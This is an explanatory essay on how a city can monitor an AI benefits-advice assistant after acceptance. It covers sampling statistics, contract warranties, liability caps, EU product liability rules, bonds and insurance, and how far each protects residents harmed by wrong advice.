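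Any change to the list in Annex A triggers the clause, so nobody has to decide first whether the change is "substantial". The supplier may object that this delays improvements. The delay is a real drawback, especially if the old version has a known fault, and the parties could agree on a shorter period for changes to a single document. The last resort would take nearly 60 caseworkers to approve 2,740 conversations a day at ten minutes each, so the city would probably have to close the assistant to most residents until the new version passed.

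### What monitoring adds and misses

Monitoring covers next year's questions, rules that the legislature has just changed, and unannounced updates, which an acceptance test can't. Monitoring needs records, so the city should take the European template's optional right to see the system's logs in real time. The final US clause requires a summary of the steps that a system records, including which model handled a request, so a buyer could see whether a cheaper model had answered.

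The city should have caseworkers read a random sample of conversations each week. If the assistant's failure rate rose to 1 in 200, a sample of 100 would miss the change about 61% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within a week, caseworkers would need to read 598 conversations, which would take about 100 hours. Spreading that reading over four weeks would cut the weekly work to 25 hours, but the assistant would make about 380 serious errors in that time.

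Complaints cost less to collect but are misleading, because people complain only about harms they notice. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 serious errors in a year. In 300 of them, a resident receives money that the city later demands back, and half of these people complain. In the other 700, the assistant wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, and only 1% find out and complain. The city would receive 150 complaints about repayments and 7 about missed benefits. It would probably conclude that repayments were the main problem, although missed benefits were more than twice as common.

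An update could make this worse while appearing to help. If the new version told more residents they didn't qualify, fewer people would be overpaid and complaints would fall, but more people would go without money that the rules allow them.

The city can look for these hidden errors where they are most likely to be. If the assistant tells residents that they don't qualify in 50,000 conversations a year, and 700 of those answers are wrong, caseworkers who check a random 213 of those 50,000 conversations have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. They would need to read 4,279 conversations sampled from all 1,000,000 to have the same chance of finding one of these errors.

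Reading transcripts won't always be enough, since the resident may have left out the fact that decides the case. For some of the 213, a caseworker should telephone the resident, with permission, and work out their entitlement from scratch. This takes much longer than ten minutes, but it could let the city pay residents money they didn't know they were owed. These calls would still miss people who gave up before the assistant answered, so the city should call some of them too.

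## Who bears the loss when a system that passed causes harm

Suppose these calls show, eight months after acceptance, that the assistant is seriously wrong in 1 in 200 conversations, five times the city's limit. The acceptance test missed this because the testers used accounts with no case history. The city has already paid, and residents have lost money. Whether anyone compensates them depends on the law of sale, the wording of the contract and how much money the supplier has.

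### What acceptance changes

In most of the United States, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) governs sales of goods. If the parties base their bargain on a description or a sample, the seller warrants that the goods will match it. A seller who knows the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill also warrants that the goods are fit for that purpose. The city's limit of 1 in 1,000 would be part of the description. A city that forgot to set a limit might still argue that the supplier knew the city wanted an assistant for benefits advice.

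Acceptance doesn't cancel these warranties, but it makes them harder to use. The buyer can no longer reject the goods. It must notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time and prove the breach. Two failures in 4,742 conversations are enough for the city to refuse the assistant before acceptance, but afterward the same result would help the supplier, because an assistant exactly at the limit would average nearly five failures.

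A US buyer can sometimes undo its acceptance of goods. Under the New York State Senate's *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, the defect must substantially reduce the goods' value to the buyer, and the buyer must have had a good reason for accepting them, such as that the defect was hard to discover or that the seller gave assurances. The buyer must also notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have, and before the goods change substantially for any reason other than their own defects.

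The city has a good case on the first two points, but the supplier could dispute the others. If caseworkers had stopped reading transcripts in the second month, the supplier could argue that the city should have found the problem much earlier. If the city had rewritten the assistant's instructions, the supplier could argue that this was no longer the product it had delivered.

Under the UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979, goods sold by sample must be free from any defect that makes their quality unsatisfactory and that a reasonable examination of the sample would not reveal. In *Godley v Perry* (1960), a six-year-old boy bought a toy catapult that broke and blinded him in one eye. The shopkeeper had bought his stock by sample, and his wife had tested the sample by pulling back the elastic. The court held that this was a reasonable examination and that the shopkeeper didn't have to test a catapult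 until it broke, so he could recover from the wholesaler.

The city's test of 4,742 conversations was far more thorough than one pull on the elastic. But the supplier could argue that a reasonable tester would have included accounts with a case history, since most residents have one. A UK buyer that has accepted goods can't return them for a hidden defect, but it can usually still claim damages.

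### Hosted services and liability caps

Both laws apply to goods, and an AI system might not count as goods. US courts have often applied Article 2 to packaged software, but they are less likely to apply it to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, which looks more like a service. In English law, a supplier of services normally promises only reasonable care and skill, so the city might have to prove carelessness as well as bad advice. The city can avoid this argument by writing the warranties into the contract and stating that they apply whether or not the assistant counts as goods.

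The supplier's standard terms may take most of these rights away. Under the UCC, sellers can disclaim implied warranties in conspicuous wording and limit what a buyer can recover. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. A supplier that builds on another company's model also has reason to insist on a low cap. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* notes that such a supplier will probably not promise its customers more than the model's provider has promised it.

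Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a cap on a supplier's liability. In the late 1980s, the council of St Albans, in England, bought software from the company ICL to help run a local tax. A fault overstated the number of taxpayers by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The contract limited ICL's liability to £100,000, but the courts held that this limit was unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. US courts are generally more willing to enforce a cap between commercial parties, so an American city would be less likely to get the same result.

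A large buyer can demand better terms. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the US government's clause overrides contractors' own commercial agreements. But the remedy in its drafts was narrow. The March 2026 draft made a contractor liable for the reasonable costs of taking the system out of service if the agency ended the contract because the system broke the "Unbiased AI Principles".

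The June draft cut this back. As Crowell & Moring explain, the contractor would owe these costs only if it had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. The government would also have to disclose enough of its reasons for the contractor to respond. The costs couldn't exceed a percentage of the contract's value, which the contracting officer would fill in later. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that bidders couldn't price the risk without knowing the percentage, and that the draft set no deadline for a repair. It suggested a deadline of 30 or 60 days. FedScoop reports that the final clause caps the costs at 25% of the affected order.

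Suppose the city used the same remedy in a contract worth $500,000 a year, with 60 days for repairs. An assistant that gave seriously wrong advice in 1 in 200 conversations would give it to about 820 more residents during those 60 days. If the supplier still failed to fix it, the city could recover at most $125,000 for removing the system. This remedy would not compensate residents, although other contract terms might.

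### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a claim that doesn't depend on a contract. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive covers software however it is supplied, including as a hosted service, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

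Only natural persons can claim, so the city can't. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a product is generally defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An assistant could pass the city's acceptance test and still be defective, because residents never agreed to the limit of 1 in 1,000.

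The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is the most common harm from bad benefits advice. A resident who missed $900 of housing support couldn't recover it under the directive. If the resident lost their home and developed depression, they might have a claim for the illness, but they would have to connect it to the advice.

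The directive makes evidence easier for claimants to obtain. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. A resident who had saved a conversation could use this procedure to get the supplier's test results and logs.

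Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists three situations where a court presumes that a product is defective: the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption based on mandatory safety rules may help few claimants against high-risk AI systems at first, because most of the AI Act's duties for those systems don't begin until December 2027 or later.

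A supplier that controlled an update can't avoid liability by arguing that the update caused the defect after the sale. But older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so two residents who received the same bad advice could have different rights if only one of their assistants is covered by the new rules.

Claimants may also have to wait for national laws, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has implemented it. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. On December 4, five days before the implementation deadline, Matheson reported that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft.

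The city's contract claim differs from a resident's claim in several ways:

| | Resident's claim under the directive | City's claim under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | A defect, damage and a causal link | A broken promise and the resulting loss |
| Losses covered | Injury, illness, property and private data | Whatever the contract covers, including financial loss |
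| Effect of passing the acceptance test | Doesn't bind the resident | May make the claim harder, or end it if the contract makes acceptance final |
| Whether a contract can cap it | No | Usually |

Neither claim is much help to a resident who has only lost money. The Commission withdrew a proposal for a separate EU law on AI liability in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). These residents must therefore rely on national law.

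### Could liability replace measurement?

If a supplier had to pay for all the harm its system caused, the city might not need to measure safety, choose a proxy for it or argue about sample sizes. The supplier knows things that no acceptance test would reveal, such as which warnings its engineers ignored. Suppose it knows of a fault that causes $1 million of harm a year and would cost $300,000 to fix. A supplier that pays for the harm will fix the fault, even if the city doesn't know about it.

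The economist Steven Shavell described the limits of this argument in 1984. Liability works well when the people who create a risk understand it better than a regulator does, but badly when victims are unlikely to sue or the harm is greater than the defendant can pay. Both problems can arise with bad benefits advice.

Most people harmed by the system's errors don't know they have lost anything. In the earlier example, only 157 of 1,000 serious errors led to a complaint. If each error cost a resident $1,000 and the supplier paid only for errors that someone complained about, it would pay $157,000 of the $1 million in losses and would save money by leaving the fault alone.

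The city could instead charge for the total harm, estimated from a random sample. Suppose caseworkers read 5,000 conversations a year, and the supplier pays $1,000 for each estimated failure above the limit. Seven failures in the sample would imply 1,400 in the year, 400 more than the limit, so the supplier would owe $400,000. But a supplier exactly at the limit would sometimes exceed it in the sample by chance, so it would pay about $175,000 a year on average despite meeting the contract.

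The city could reduce this unfairness by charging only when caseworkers find at least ten failures. A supplier with exactly the permitted failure rate would then pay in about 3% of years, but one with twice that rate would avoid paying in 46% of years. Liability gives the supplier a reason to be careful, but the city still needs a definition of failure, a fair sample and reliable judges.

A supplier's limited assets can also weaken its incentive to fix flaws. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance each year of exposing every resident's records and causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so a repair that costs $100,000 is worthwhile. But a supplier with $2 million can't lose more than $2 million. Its expected loss is only $20,000, so it would be better off risking bankruptcy than paying for the repair.

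The harm also falls mainly on people who didn't sign the contract. Contract damages normally compensate the buyer for its own losses, and a city that funds a benefit may save money when an eligible resident doesn't claim it. Residents may have no claim against the government either. Charles Richmond, a retired US Navy welder, lost six months of disability benefits after an official gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the advice couldn't entitle him to money that the statute didn't allow. The contract should therefore let the city recover residents' losses and require it to pass the money on to them.

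Liability works better for harms that are easy to see and small enough for the supplier to pay for. For example, if the assistant's advice leads to overpayments, the city's records will show every dollar it later demands back.

### One year's harm against a cap and a bond

The city can compare the likely harm with the money available to pay for it. The table below assumes that:

- the city has 1,000,000 conversations a year, and each seriously wrong one costs a resident $1,000 on average;
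- the supplier charges $500,000 a year, and the contract caps its liability at the same amount;
- the supplier owes residents' losses only for failures above the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the city detects all of them;
- a performance bond guarantees $250,000. This is a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay if the supplier doesn't. It doesn't raise the cap.

| Failure rate | Expected harm | Harm above the limit | Paid by a solvent supplier | Paid by the surety if the supplier is bankrupt |
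|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 in 500 | $2 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $5 million | $4 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 50 | $20 million | $19 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |

If the system fails at the permitted rate, residents lose $1 million a year and the supplier owes nothing, because it has met the contract. The city chose that limit, so it should probably set aside about $1 per conversation to compensate residents. At a failure rate of 1 in 200, even a solvent supplier pays for only a tenth of the harm.

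The cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to improve. The supplier reaches its maximum payment at 1,500 failures a year, or about 1 in 667, and owes nothing more under this clause for further failures, although it might still lose the contract.

The average loss of $1,000 per failure is the least certain assumption. If it were $200, a system that failed in 1 in 200 conversations would cause $800,000 of harm above the limit, and a payment up to the cap would cover more than half of that. The city could estimate the average by asking caseworkers to record the likely loss from each failure they find.

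### Insurance, bonds and withheld payment

Insurance can cover harm that would bankrupt the supplier. It may also improve safety if the insurer charges careful suppliers less. But the insurer, like the city, may be unable to distinguish a safe assistant from one that only does well in tests. It would then charge both suppliers the same premium, and neither would save money by being safer. Some policies also exclude harm from AI, or payments that the supplier owes only because of a contract, so the city should read the policy as well as the certificate of insurance.

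A performance bond is most useful if the supplier may go bankrupt. The surety will usually examine the supplier's finances before issuing the bond, because it expects to recover anything it pays from the supplier. That makes the bond evidence that the supplier can pay its debts, but not that its assistant is safe.

Withholding payment is simpler because the city already has the money. It could hold back $100,000 of the fee until caseworkers finish their yearly review, and the supplier would have to sue to get it if the parties disagreed. If the supplier borrows at 10% a year, the delay would cost it about $10,000, which it would probably add to its price. The $100,000 is still small compared with $4 million of harm.

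The city could combine these protections in one clause:

> Acceptance does not waive any claim for a defect that the acceptance test did not reveal. Each year, caseworkers shall judge 5,000 conversations drawn at random. If at least ten contain seriously wrong advice, the supplier shall pay $1,000 for each estimated failure that year beyond 1 per 1,000 conversations, up to $5 million. The city shall use this money to compensate residents. The supplier shall hold insurance that covers these payments and does not exclude AI. The city may withhold $100,000 of the annual fee until the review ends. The $5 million limit does not apply if the supplier concealed a defect it knew about.

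Courts may refuse to enforce a fixed payment that is out of proportion to the harm, so the city should keep the evidence behind its $1,000 figure. The supplier will also charge for the risk. If it thought there was a 5% chance that its assistant would fail in one of every 200 conversations, it would expect to pay about $200,000 a year, or 40% of its current fee. A council might find that too expensive, but under the $500,000 cap residents would bear most of the risk.
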